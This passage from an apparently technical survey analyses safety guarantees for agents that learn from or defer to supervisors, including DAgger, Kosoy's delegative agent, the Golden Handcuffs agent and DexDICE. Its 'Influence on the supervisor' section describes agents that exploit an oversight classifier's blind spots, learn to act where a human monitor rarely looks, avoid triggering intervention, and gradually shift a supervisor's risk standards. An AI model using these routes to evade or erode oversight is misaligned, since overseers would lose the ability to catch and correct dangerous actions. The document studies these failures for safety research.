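where n is the number of independent safe pairs, δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, and κ₀ is the share of safe pairs whose ideal scores are too low to separate reliably. The classifier's error must also be less than half the gap it has to detect. Under these and some technical conditions, an ideal policy confined to the accepted pairs has probability zero of leaving the safe demonstrator's support, unless the guarantee fails.

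These conditions are hard to meet. If κ is 0.01, as in the experiments, δ is 5 per cent and κ₀ is zero, the formula requires more than 18,400 independent pairs. The main benchmark used ten safe trajectories per task, so each trajectory would need more than 1,800 steps, and successive steps are not independent. On 11 tasks, the classifier scored between 0.64 and 0.95 on a standard measure of how well it separates pairs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The policy the method produces in practice also gives every action some probability, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Seo and colleagues reduce this problem by moving each proposed action into the estimated safe support, but they acknowledge that this cannot eliminate it.

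Without pointwise soundness, the theorem guarantees only that the learner stays within the demonstrator's support, whether or not that is safe. Suppose the safe driver rolls through one stop sign in 200 and the fast driver rolls through all of them. Rolling through is then within the safe driver's support. An ideal learner may roll through every stop sign, because the constraint limits which actions it can take but not how often it takes them. The threshold might exclude such a rare action in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

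The benchmark did not satisfy the premise either. The theory requires a safe trajectory to have zero cost, but Seo and colleagues counted a simulated trajectory as safe if its total cost was below a limit of 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task. DexDICE kept its average cost within the limit on 31 of 38 tasks, and a variant that instead penalised distance from the safe demonstrations did so on 32. But DexDICE had the best return of any safe method on 19 tasks, compared with 9 for the variant. In a separate test on one task, DexDICE still had low costs after the researchers replaced a moderate share of its safe demonstrations with unsafe ones. This suggests that the method can tolerate some errors in screening, although the theorem assumes there are none.

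They also trained a mobile robot on recordings of a human operator, and it reached its goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle. A robot trained only to copy the operator's cautious runs was too close to an obstacle 3.8 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning as before, ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

Screening demonstrations replaces the assumption that the demonstrator is safe with the assumption that the checker is reliable. Suppose one demonstration in 100 is unsafe and the checker misses one unsafe demonstration in ten. Then about one in 1,000 accepted demonstrations is unsafe, and a set of 500 has about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one unsafe demonstration. Pointwise soundness requires a checker who never misses one, but a theorem that tolerates a small failure rate could use this checker's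 work.

### Other premises in recent imitation work

Some methods avoid the need for a safe demonstrator by giving the learner the safety rules. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, alternate ordinary imitation with steps that pull the learner's actions towards a known safe set. In a simulated racing task, this cut the share of episodes with a violation from 15 to 1 per cent without slowing the laps. Under certain conditions, violations on the states used for training provably disappear in the limit. The designers must therefore specify the rules correctly and choose training states that cover the situations the learner will meet.

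*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) assumes that the demonstrator obeys unwritten rules and is close to optimal within them. The learner tries to match how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action, so it should take costly actions about as often. Like a transfer theorem, this keeps the learner's expected cost close to the demonstrator's, whatever that cost is.

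*DEMONSTRATE* (2025) needs a much stronger premise because it infers the rules from what the demonstrator did not do. It simulates random alternatives to each demonstration and keeps those that do better on the demonstrator's objective. It concludes that these break a rule, since an optimal demonstrator would otherwise have chosen them. If a driver takes a longer route because she doesn't know about a shortcut, the method marks the shortcut as forbidden. That error makes the learner too cautious. If the driver breaks a rule herself, however, the learner may treat her action as permitted.

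*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) tries to avoid using written rules or labels that mark some demonstrations as bad. Its method uses only unlabelled observations to learn a function that discourages movement towards unsafe regions. This saves the designers work, but they have no independent check if the demonstrators treat a hazard as normal.

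### More than one supervisor

Several supervisors can be much safer than one if any of them can block an action, because only one needs to recognise the danger. Suppose two supervisors each miss one dangerous action in 1,000. If their errors are independent, only one in a million gets past both. Testing each supervisor on 3,000 dangerous actions would then seem to give as much assurance as testing one supervisor on three million.

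The opposite happens if the agent avoids only what every supervisor avoids. Any one supervisor can then make an action acceptable, so all of them must be safe. If ten supervisors each have an independent 1 per cent chance of having an unsafe habit, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 per cent. The Golden Handcuffs agent has this weakness, and so does DexDICE when it pools demonstrations from several people. Seo and colleagues treat the pool as the work of a single demonstrator, who might do anything that any of the original ones might do. They note that this combined demonstrator is safe if all the original ones are.

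Giving each supervisor a veto can stop an agent from acting at all. If two guides cross a bog by different safe paths, there may be no step that both would take, so an agent that takes only shared steps would be stuck. The guides could instead judge each other's steps, but they would have to recognise safe ground on paths they do not use.

The larger problem is that supervisors tend to make the same mistakes. They may have had the same training, use the same faulty instrument or find the same situations difficult. Suppose two supervisors both find the same one in 500 situations difficult, and each fails in half of those and never elsewhere. Each then fails in one situation in 1,000 overall. Even if their errors in the difficult situations are independent, both fail in a quarter of them, or one situation in 2,000 overall. This is 500 times the rate we would get by multiplying their overall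 failure rates.

Adding more supervisors helps only with errors that they do not share. If each fails once in 1,000 trials and one in ten of those errors is common to all of them, they all fail together at least once in 10,000 trials, however many supervisors there are. Testing each supervisor separately cannot reveal these shared errors. To show directly that a group fails together at most once in a million trials, testers would have to observe about three million trials of the whole group without a joint failure. Using several supervisors therefore reduces the testing needed only if testers can argue that their errors are independent, for example because one is a person and the other is a mechanical brake.

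### Aims, errors and actions

A more fundamental objection is that behaviour does not reveal what a person is trying to do. *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides a person's policy into a reward function, which represents her aims, and a planner, which turns those aims into actions and represents her abilities and errors. It shows that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner.

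Suppose a driver always slows down before a bridge. She may care about safety and judge the bridge correctly, or she may want to drive fast but overestimate the danger. She may even want to crash but be very bad at choosing actions that would cause one. Observers cannot rule out any of these explanations from her actions alone, even if they know what she would do in every possible situation.

Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. One very simple explanation is that the driver is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Another is that she wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action for her aims. Neither is much more complex than a description of her policy. The explanation most people would find reasonable, that she has ordinary human aims and makes ordinary errors, may well be more complex than both.

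Despite this result, designers can still test a premise that is only about actions and their consequences. For example, 30,000 journeys without a collision support the premise that the driver causes a collision in at most one journey in 10,000, whatever her reasons for slowing down. An imitator that slows down when she does is equally safe under all three explanations.

The result matters when the premise refers to what is good or bad. Any policy is optimal for some reward function, so designers cannot tell from a record of actions whether a supervisor is optimal, or how reliably she pursues her aims, unless they already know her aims. The first version of Kosoy's theorem depends on such a premise, because the agent has to infer the reward from a nearly optimal advisor. The claim that a supervisor avoids traps also depends on values, since a trap is defined by a loss of value. Designers can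 test that claim only after deciding which losses count, for instance by specifying a reward function or a list of events.

The same difficulty affects methods that infer safety rules from behaviour. Seo and colleagues call inferring hidden costs from demonstrations ill-posed, because many cost functions fit the same behaviour. DexDICE avoids this inference by having people label whole demonstrations as safe. The labellers must then judge what is safe, which the demonstrator's behaviour alone could not determine.

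## Whether a supervisor stays safe once the agent calls on it

Ebtekar and Cohen leave open how feasible it is for mentors never to cause a bad event when each one "inherits the past actions of other policies". A supervisor who is perfectly safe when acting alone can fail after taking over from another policy, even if she behaves no differently.

### Safe alone, unsafe after a handover

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry. Its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. A driver who has just taken over needs a second to react, while the car covers another 20 metres. When she drives the whole way herself, she brakes long before the last 45 metres and never hits anything. But if the agent hands over 40 metres from the lorry, she has only 20 metres left when she starts to brake, and she hits the lorry at about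 9 metres per second.

Whether the driver satisfies the supervisor premise depends on its wording. She never has a collision when she drives alone, and she never takes a trap action in Kosoy's sense, because braking is the best action left. But she is in control when the car hits the lorry, so she breaks the premise that the Golden Handcuffs agent needs. The theorem about that agent still holds, because it guarantees only that a mentor will be in control the first time a collision happens.

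Kosoy's agent should hand over earlier, because a sane advisor would never drive past the last point where braking still works. But in Kosoy's model, delegation takes effect immediately, so that point is 25 metres from the lorry instead of 45. An agent that has learned the limit exactly could therefore hand over 20 metres too late.

A handover can also go wrong when it happens on time. Suppose a chemical tank explodes if both of its valves are open. One mentor always uses the first valve and leaves it open, while another always uses the second. Neither causes an explosion when working alone. If the second mentor takes over from the first and works as usual, the tank explodes. To prevent this, she would have to check the first valve, which is always closed when she works alone, and her record cannot show whether she would.

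Handing control back creates the same problem in reverse. Under the Golden Handcuffs agent's safety rule, a mentor acts for a single step. The optimiser then takes over again if its expected value has recovered; otherwise, the next step may go to a different mentor. A mentor who explores keeps control for a preset number of steps, whether or not she has finished what she is doing, so a driver who pulls out to overtake could lose control of the car while still in the oncoming lane. She could shut the agent down instead, which works well in a chemical plant where stopping is safe, but less well for a car facing oncoming traffic.

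### Errors that compound

Researchers in imitation learning encountered this problem in learners. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that a learner's actions influence which states it sees next, whereas ordinary supervised learning assumes training and test data come from the same distribution.

Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the states that the expert visits, and a run has T steps. Its first mistake may take it to a state the expert never visited, and in the worst case it then makes a mistake at every later step. Each of the T steps has at most an ε chance of being the first mistake, and a run contains at most T mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes is at most εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this bound is 10. The exact worst-case figure is about 4.9, because about nine runs in ten contain no mistake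 and the others contain 51 on average.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger as a remedy:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on her actions.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the algorithm records the states it reaches.
3. The expert states what she would do in each of those states.
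4. The learner trains again on all the data so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

The extra cost is then at most uTε, where the cost of each step is between 0 and 1. Here ε is the error rate in the states the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1 and ε is again 0.001, the bound is 0.1 instead of 10.

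So u measures how well the expert copes with a handover. Ross and colleagues explain that u stays small if she can recover from the learner's mistakes and return within a few steps to states she would have reached anyway. For example, u is small for a driver who can steer a drifting car back into its lane. If the learner's mistakes lead to situations like the one with the lorry, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then 10 again.

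If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u cannot exceed 1, however badly she copes. But then the figure of 0.1 only measures how closely the learner copies her, including any bad advice she gives in states she would never enter. The error rate may also be higher than before, because recovering from mistakes can be harder to learn than doing the task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that DAgger's bounds depend on the loss the learner can achieve in the states it visits, and do not guarantee its performance with a finite amount of data.

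DAgger can fail even if the expert answers every query correctly. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) prove this with a small example in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. A learner can represent only two policies, "always left" and "always right". At the first junction, the left road is better. After that, the expert turns left at every junction on the left road and right at every junction on the right road. After a few unlucky demonstrations, the learner starts with "always right". On each run, the expert correctly answers "left" once and "right" twice. Most of the answers are "right", so the learner never changes its policy. Ordinary demonstrations would eventually have taught it to go left. A learner that could represent "left first, then right" would not get stuck.

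More recent theory weakens the case for asking about such states at all. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies a learner that only copies recorded demonstrations. The learner trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it more the less probability it gave the expert's action. The analysis assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that the expert's policy is among the learner's candidates, and that the learner uses one rule for all steps. Under these assumptions, the reward the learner loses grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps, the bound on lost reward is about 1.4 out of a possible 100, up to a constant factor. The older analysis gives 138, which is uninformative because the learner can lose at most 100.

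The older analysis starts from an error rate per step, whereas Foster and colleagues bound how far the learner's whole runs can differ from the expert's. They also prove that interactive queries cannot improve on their result without further assumptions. Copying has a safety advantage because the expert acts alone in every demonstration and never has to judge a state that the learner produced. But the theorem concerns average reward, and a shortfall that grows with T² can be unavoidable if the expert sometimes acts at random. Foster and colleagues also accept that interaction may still help in practice.

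### People as supervisors

People struggle to give advice about a run they are not controlling. Laskey and colleagues had ten students teach a robot to separate one object from a cluster on a table. In one condition, the students gave 60 demonstrations with a game controller. In the other, they gave 20 demonstrations, then watched half-speed videos of 40 runs by the robot and marked with a mouse what it should have done. The robot succeeded about 60 per cent of the time after demonstrations alone, but only about 40 per cent after the mix of demonstrations and corrections.

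Five of the students then controlled the robot directly and tried to reproduce their own movements by marking them with the mouse. The marked and actual movements had a correlation of 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm, so what a student marked was a poor guide to what the same student did when in control. This was a small pilot study, and part of the difference in success may come from the harder states the robot visited.

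Sharing control causes other problems. In one version of DAgger, a weighted coin toss determines at every step whether the expert or the learner acts. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) warns that a human expert then experiences something like a delay in the controls and changes how she acts. It compares this to a pilot who makes an aircraft oscillate by repeatedly overcorrecting. Switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each would keep it stable on its own.

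In HG-DAgger, the expert therefore takes over when she chooses and keeps control until she hands it back. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars, in simulation and in a real car with simulated obstacles. Each learner started from 10,000 of the expert's actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect the apparent delay made the expert's actions less reliable. They also acknowledge that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly recognise and react to danger.

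A supervisor may also have to watch for danger for a very long time. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested human intervention on three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched a new agent play a slowed-down game and blocked every catastrophic action. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and used it to oversee the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

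| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. But the success of oversight depended on agents attempting catastrophes often. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation and the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, so collecting the 120 examples that were enough to train the Blocker would take about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days, and the supervisor would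 watch for 22 hours between dangerous actions.

The supervisor also had to keep watching unless something replaced her. After the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten, because it kept forgetting what it had learned about catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a game with hazards in many rooms would need at least a year of human oversight. These figures are for 2017 agents, which needed millions of frames to learn a simple game, but a supervisor of any agent that rarely errs also has to wait a long time between errors.

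As an agent improves, its supervisor may also react later. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) models an expert who adds up the agent's errors over a recent window and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold. Distraction raises the threshold, and so does trust that the agent will correct itself. Suppose the window is 30 steps and a car drifts off course with an error of 0.1 per step. An expert with a threshold of 1 takes over after 11 steps, and one with a threshold of 2 takes over after 21. An expert with a threshold of 4 never takes over, because the total within the window never exceeds 3.

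Delays also occurred when a human expert supervised the simulated agents. Sometimes the expert did not react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the agent would recover. In some cases, the expert took control too late to prevent a crash. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes reaction time as a general source of delay, so the record of an intervention includes states the learner should avoid.

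An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a late intervention. If the expert takes over just before a robot hits a tree, the robot may learn to avoid trees without learning to stay on the path. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask the expert afterwards how late each intervention was, and use the answers to estimate which earlier actions to discourage. They report fewer crashes in simulation. But their method assumes that everything the expert does after taking over is optimal, which is least plausible when the expert took over too late.

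### Influence on the supervisor

An agent can sometimes earn more reward by changing what its supervisor sees or wants, even if it doesn't understand her. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets an agent repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the agent began running along the top of the screen to a corner and letting its pursuer, the Coyote, kill it there. The Blocker failed to recognise this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

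Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The agent had exploited the Blocker's mistakes without any plan to deceive it. It tried many things and repeated whatever earned points.

The same process can affect a human supervisor. Suppose she misses one dangerous action in 100, always in a part of the screen she rarely watches. If the agent gains from dangerous actions and loses reward when she blocks them, it will learn to take them there. She will then miss nearly all of them, although her eyesight and judgement have not changed. If testers measured her error rate at 1 per cent before the agent adapted to her, that figure no longer applies.

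Some training methods give the agent a direct incentive to avoid intervention. According to *UniIntervene++*, RLIF gives the agent a negative reward whenever a human starts to intervene. The agent then has a reason to drive well, but it has an equally good reason to do anything else that keeps the supervisor from intervening, such as drifting too slowly for her to notice.

An agent can also shift a supervisor's standards. Suppose she approves any plan that is at most 10 per cent riskier than the last one she approved. After 25 plans that each add the full 10 per cent, she accepts almost 11 times the original risk. She has followed the same rule throughout, but she would have rejected the last plan if she had seen it first.

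Kosoy deals with influence by treating corrupt states, in which the reward signal or the advisor is no longer reliable, as traps. This requires a lot of the advisor, who has to recognise a step towards her own manipulation before it affects her and needs a nearly optimal way of doing the task that carries no risk of corruption. If the task is to read the agent's recommendations, she may have no such option, because the recommendations could themselves change her mind.

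Kosoy's definition also needs a sharp line between corrupt and uncorrupt states, but in the example of the 25 plans, no single approval clearly crosses it. Kosoy has suggested replacing the line with a continuous measure, which would also cover gradual changes in the advisor's values.

The reward theorem of Plaut and colleagues limits the agent's influence on its mentor, although it has no explicit notion of corruption. If the state includes the mentor's beliefs, the agent is at most slightly more likely than the mentor alone to reach states where those beliefs have changed. But the agent in that model observes the whole state, so it would have to observe her beliefs.

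### Earlier handovers and other remedies

Handing over earlier solves the problem with the lorry, but how much earlier depends on the slowest driver the designers must allow for. At 20 metres per second, a driver who takes three seconds to react needs 85 metres to stop, and one who takes five seconds needs 125. If obstacles can first appear at 40 metres, no handover at that speed is early enough for either driver, so the car must brake by itself or drive more slowly. With a three-second reaction time, it could not exceed about 11 metres per second. The agent therefore has to stay in situations where a handover would still work, even while nothing is wrong.

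When the environment can wait, there is a simpler solution. Saunders and colleagues suggest that an agent could block any action whose result it suspects would be unfamiliar, and leave it for a person to judge later, taking as long as they need. This suits a program that sends payments better than one that drives a car.

The agent also needs a rule for when to ask. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, which asks for help in novel or risky states. It treats a state as novel when several versions of its policy disagree, and as risky when it estimates a low chance of completing the task. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains an agent to predict when a human supervisor would intervene and to ask for help then. This method needed fewer interventions than other methods in simulated driving and grid worlds, but the experiments involved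 no real people.

If a supervisor intervenes late, an agent that learns from those interventions when to ask for help will also ask late. HG-DAgger has a related weakness. It records how uncertain the learner was each time the expert took over, and averages the last quarter of these values to get a threshold for danger. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a later system could use this threshold to decide when to hand control to a safer controller. But because the threshold is an average, the expert will usually have taken over at a lower uncertainty in some of the recorded cases, and in those cases the system would have waited longer than she did.

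An agent that asks for help earlier usually asks more often, and each handover adds risk. Control could instead pass gradually. *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision* (2019) uses a weighted average of the supervisor's and the learner's policies, and shifts the weight towards the learner as training proceeds. This avoids sudden switches, but the average of two safe actions can be unsafe. If the supervisor would pass a parked car on the left and the learner would pass it on the right, the average may steer into it.

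Designers could instead strengthen the premise. Let p(h) be the probability that the supervisor causes the bad event if she takes over after history h. Her record when acting alone gives evidence only about p at the start of a run. The stronger premise is that p(h) is at most δ for every history after which the agent might hand over. The braking controller for the cart satisfies this with δ = 0, at least in its model, because its shield keeps the cart where it can still stop. No human driver can satisfy it if the agent may hand over 40 metres from the lorry. The premise therefore depends partly on what the agent does before handing over, so designers cannot establish it by examining the supervisor alone.

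It also requires the supervisor to have a policy for situations she would never create. Ebtekar and Cohen define each mentor's policy over all possible histories of actions, observations and rewards, so the second valve operator has a definite policy for the case where the first valve is already open. But we cannot tell from the definition what she would do. With four actions and 100 steps, there are about 10^60 possible action sequences, and her own runs cover almost none of them. The histories also do not record who chose each action. If she would check the valves only after learning that someone else had been in control, her observations must include that information.

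A more practical way to find out what a supervisor does after a handover is to create handovers deliberately. Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, push an expert towards danger during its demonstrations. At each step, their program estimates which disturbance would bring the robot closest to a collision and adds it to the expert's command. It records the command the expert intended, so the training data includes examples of how to recover. In simulation, a four-legged robot trained on 80 such demonstrations collided with obstacles in about 25 per cent of runs, less often than one trained on ordinary demonstrations. The expert was a planning program, so the result does not show how well a person would recover from the same disturbances.

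Human supervisors could practise in a simulator that hands them control at awkward moments, and testers could count the failures. By the earlier rule, 3,000 independent handovers without a failure support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000. But this figure applies only to the kinds of handover in the test. When developers retrain the agent, it gets into different situations and may call on the supervisor less often, which would leave her with less practice. The testers then have to start again.

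## What a false premise does to each guarantee

Suppose the supervisor has a one in a billion chance of taking a trap action in every situation. Over a million steps on her own, she would have a 0.1 per cent chance of entering a trap. Testers would need about three billion trials without a failure to support such a low rate, so designers could easily mistake her for a supervisor who never enters traps. Some agents would roughly double her 0.1 per cent risk, and another would raise it to 50 per cent.

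### An advisor who is almost sane

Kosoy's agent delegates when some surviving hypothesis assigns probability exactly zero to the advisor taking the intended action. Suppose that the advisor in the two-environment example takes the trap action with probability 10^(−9), and that both hypotheses correctly include this. Neither hypothesis gives any action probability zero, so every action passes the check. The agent picks a hypothesis at random and takes the best action under it. With probability 1/2, it picks the wrong hypothesis and enters the trap on its first step without consulting the advisor.

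This risk is 500 million times the advisor's, and no lower than it would be without an advisor. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the advisor is sane under every hypothesis.

The agent does much better if its hypotheses wrongly rule out the advisor taking the trap action. It then delegates its first step, and the risk is only 10^(−9). The same reasoning applies to larger problems. With an otherwise identical advisor who never lapses, the agent's run would be the same until the real advisor's first lapse, which can happen only during a delegation. Lapses therefore increase the risk by at most 10^(−9) times the expected number of delegations. For the roughly 6,000 delegations calculated earlier for ten hypotheses, that is about six in a million.

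In this figure, every lapse counts as fatal, even one that does no immediate harm, because the agent may take such a lapse as proof that the action is safe. If b enters the trap one time in ten, an agent misled this way takes b every round and lasts ten rounds on average.

In the 2021 discussion that followed the announcement of the imitator, Cohen asked whether there was any limit on the probability that Kosoy's agent would enter a trap that the advisor enters with probability 10^(−9). Kosoy confirmed that there was none, but said that the result extends easily to an advisor who takes unsafe actions with a probability δ far below ε, the minimum probability of an optimal action. Kosoy had worked out the details only for δ = 0.

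One way to make this change is to replace the zero in the agent's check with a threshold between δ and ε. If ε is 0.1 and the threshold is one in a million, the agent in the example again delegates its first step, and its risk falls from one half to one in a billion. If the threshold is one in ten billion, the agent never delegates and the risk returns to one half. The designers therefore need an upper limit on the advisor's error rate that holds for every trap, though they don't need to know the exact rate.

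Cohen wanted to avoid relying on such a limit. There may be countless traps, each with its own error rate, and he sought a bound on the ratio of the agent's risk to the advisor's that holds even if the programmers know none of these rates. His imitator needs only a guess at the prior weight of the true policy. Kosoy attributed the difference to the agents' goals, since the imitator only has to match its demonstrator, whereas Kosoy's agent has to earn nearly optimal reward, which the advisor does not. Designers who know neither δ nor ε can let their assumed values shrink as the planning horizon grows. Regret then still tends to zero, but they have no figure for it at any particular horizon.

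Kosoy also pointed to the softer definition in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, under which the advisor's probability of a harmful action need not be zero. If she has a 10^(−9) probability of entering a trap that destroys all attainable value, her reliability β is about 20.7. Kosoy's upper bound on the agent's risk of an unsafe action over t rounds is roughly t^(2/3)/β. For this advisor, the bound is about 22 per cent over ten rounds and reaches 100 per cent by round 94. If she erred a thousand times as often, it would reach 100 per cent by round 51. The softer definition therefore allows an imperfect advisor, but the bound improves only a little when she errs far less often.

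*Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, a follow-up to that essay, also covers partial corruption, where the advisor becomes less reliable in some states but does not behave arbitrarily.

### An imitator that stays close to the supervisor's risk

The same violation has little effect on the conservative imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. As long as the true policy is among the leading models, the imitator itself takes the trap action with probability at most 10^(−9). If it queries the demonstrator instead, the demonstrator takes the trap action with probability 10^(−9). The total is at most 2 × 10^(−9) per step, or 0.2 per cent over a million steps.

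This simple sum gives a much better bound than the general theorem of Cohen and colleagues on unlikely events. Suppose the demonstrator, acting alone, causes an event with probability 10^(−9), there are two actions, the true policy has a prior weight w of 0.5, and the imitator's threshold α for dropping a model is 0.005. The theorem's bound is then above 1 even for a one-step run. But the simple sum needs a stronger assumption, that the demonstrator is nearly safe in every situation, including those the imitator creates, and we cannot establish this from records of her own runs.

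The imitator may also drop the true policy from its leading models, with probability at most α/w. If α is a thousandth of w, as before, this limit is 0.1 per cent, a million times the demonstrator's risk per step. To lower the limit to that risk, 10^(−9), the designers would have to make α a million times smaller, which would also make the theorem's limit on the expected number of queries in a given run a million times larger.

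### How many precedents free the optimiser

A lapse by one of its mentors does not always free the Golden Handcuffs optimiser to repeat the action. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimiser can cause the nth occurrence of an event E only if

n · log²(n + 1) > L · 2^(−K(E) − C),

where the logarithm is binary, −L is the imagined penalty, K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. Suppose the right side is 100. The left side is 99.3 for n = 9 and 119.7 for n = 10. The optimiser therefore cannot cause any of the first nine occurrences, but it may cause the tenth.

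If the designers choose the smallest L that the theorem requires for the first occurrence, the right side is 1, and a single lapse lifts the restriction. Protecting the first nine occurrences requires an L 100 times as large, which also raises the limit on safety deferrals a hundredfold. Even a right side of a million protects only about the first 6,300 occurrences.

This margin is useful for harms that can happen repeatedly, such as releases of waste. It doesn't help with a trap, where the first lapse is irreversible. All the risk then comes from the mentors, and each step on which a mentor acts adds 10^(−9). With the settings used earlier and L = 1,000, the limit of about 7 million safety deferrals keeps the expected number of lapses during them below about 0.007. Raising L to about a million covers events that take ten more bits to describe, but the limit rises to 7.3 billion deferrals,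 which allows about seven expected lapses. The true numbers may be much lower, but protecting against more kinds of event can require more help from fallible mentors.

### When the error enters the benchmark

In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor, so the mentor's error lowers the standard. If the mentor's risk is 10^(−9) per step, she has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within a million steps. In one dimension with a local-generalization constant of 1, and ignoring other constants and logarithms, the agent's regret over that period is about 3 per cent, so the mentor's error adds little. The two risks are equal at about 16 million steps, after which the mentor's is larger. Plaut and colleagues note that their bound still limits how quickly the agent becomes unsafe, even if the mentor will eventually cause a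 catastrophe.

This works if the action itself is risky, for example because even the best manoeuvre fails once in a billion times. It works less well if the mentor occasionally chooses a different, fatal action. In this model she takes one fixed action in each state, so any lapse must be tied to particular states, such as a tiny patch of road near a cliff where she accelerates instead of braking. Local generalization then fails for every constant, as it did with the mentor who walked right up to the ledge, and the theorem no longer applies.

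For a run of a million steps and the settings used above, the limits on the risk are as follows:

| Who acts | Limit on the risk | Main source of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | 0.1% | Her own lapses |
| Kosoy's agent, if its hypotheses record the lapses | None; the risk is 50% in the two-environment example | It never delegates |
| Kosoy's agent, if its hypotheses rule lapses out | 0.0006% from lapses, plus up to 9% | Discarding the true hypothesis |
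| Conservative imitator | 0.3% | Lapses, and dropping the true policy |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 at each step | 1% | Lapses made ten times as likely |
| Agent with a divergence of at most 1 nat from the supervisor | 22% | Spending the whole budget on the trap |
| Golden Handcuffs agent, if L is large enough for this event | 0.1% | Lapses by mentors |
| Agent that asks in unfamiliar states | About 3% | Regret |

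The table doesn't rank the designs, because they achieve different things. The imitator earns little more than its demonstrator, for example, and the Golden Handcuffs figure requires a short program that can recognise the trap action.

### A supervisor outside the agent's hypotheses

If the true policy is not among the imitator's candidates, its prior weight is zero and α/w gives no limit. The travel-agency example of Cohen and colleagues shows how a tiny mismatch can become a large one. The candidate policies in the example include each restaurant feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and some clients insist on a Michelin star every time. Suppose the travel agent forgets the star once in a billion bookings, and the client forgives her. That one lapse rules out every candidate that always orders a star. The best remaining candidates order one two times in three. Once they are the only leading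 models, the imitator leaves out the star in a third of these clients' bookings without asking for help.

A candidate that orders the star with probability 1 − 10^(−9) would prevent this, so the imitator is safer if its candidates give some probability to anything the demonstrator might do by accident. Kosoy's original check requires the opposite, because it works only if some hypotheses rule out certain actions completely.

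For the agent that asks in unfamiliar states, the guarantee limits only how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best policy in its class. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the learner made about a thousand mistakes in 10^12 steps, each adding a risk of at most one in a million. If the best policy in the class differs from the mentor on one step in a thousand, the learner may make a billion mistakes. The limit on the total extra risk then rises from 0.1 per cent to far above 100 per cent, so it rules nothing out. The limit stays within 1 per cent only if the best policy differs from the mentor on no more than about one step in 100 million.

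The safety proof for the Golden Handcuffs agent avoids this problem because the agent only records what its mentors have done and has no hypotheses about them.

### A supervisor who can see more than the agent

An agent can copy a safe supervisor perfectly and still be dangerous if the supervisor acts on information the agent lacks. Suppose a van is often parked on a narrow street, and one time in 100 a pedestrian is about to step out from behind it. The supervisor sits high enough to see over the van and brakes exactly when someone is there. The agent's camera is lower and shows the same picture whether or not someone is there.

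To the robot, the driver appears to brake at random in 1 per cent of cases. A faithful copy does the same, so it fails to brake for 99 pedestrians in 100. The robot therefore hits someone on about one pass in 100, although the driver never hits anyone. More demonstrations would only make the robot more certain that 1 per cent is the right frequency. Its leading models would all make the same prediction, so it would stop asking the driver.

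The theorem of Cohen and colleagues excludes this case by requiring a fair setting, where the effect of an action does not depend on who chose it. This case is unfair in that sense, because driving on carries no risk when the driver chooses it but about a 1 per cent risk when the robot does. The driver chooses it only when the road is clear. Designers might not think of this as unfair, since the street is the same for both cars.

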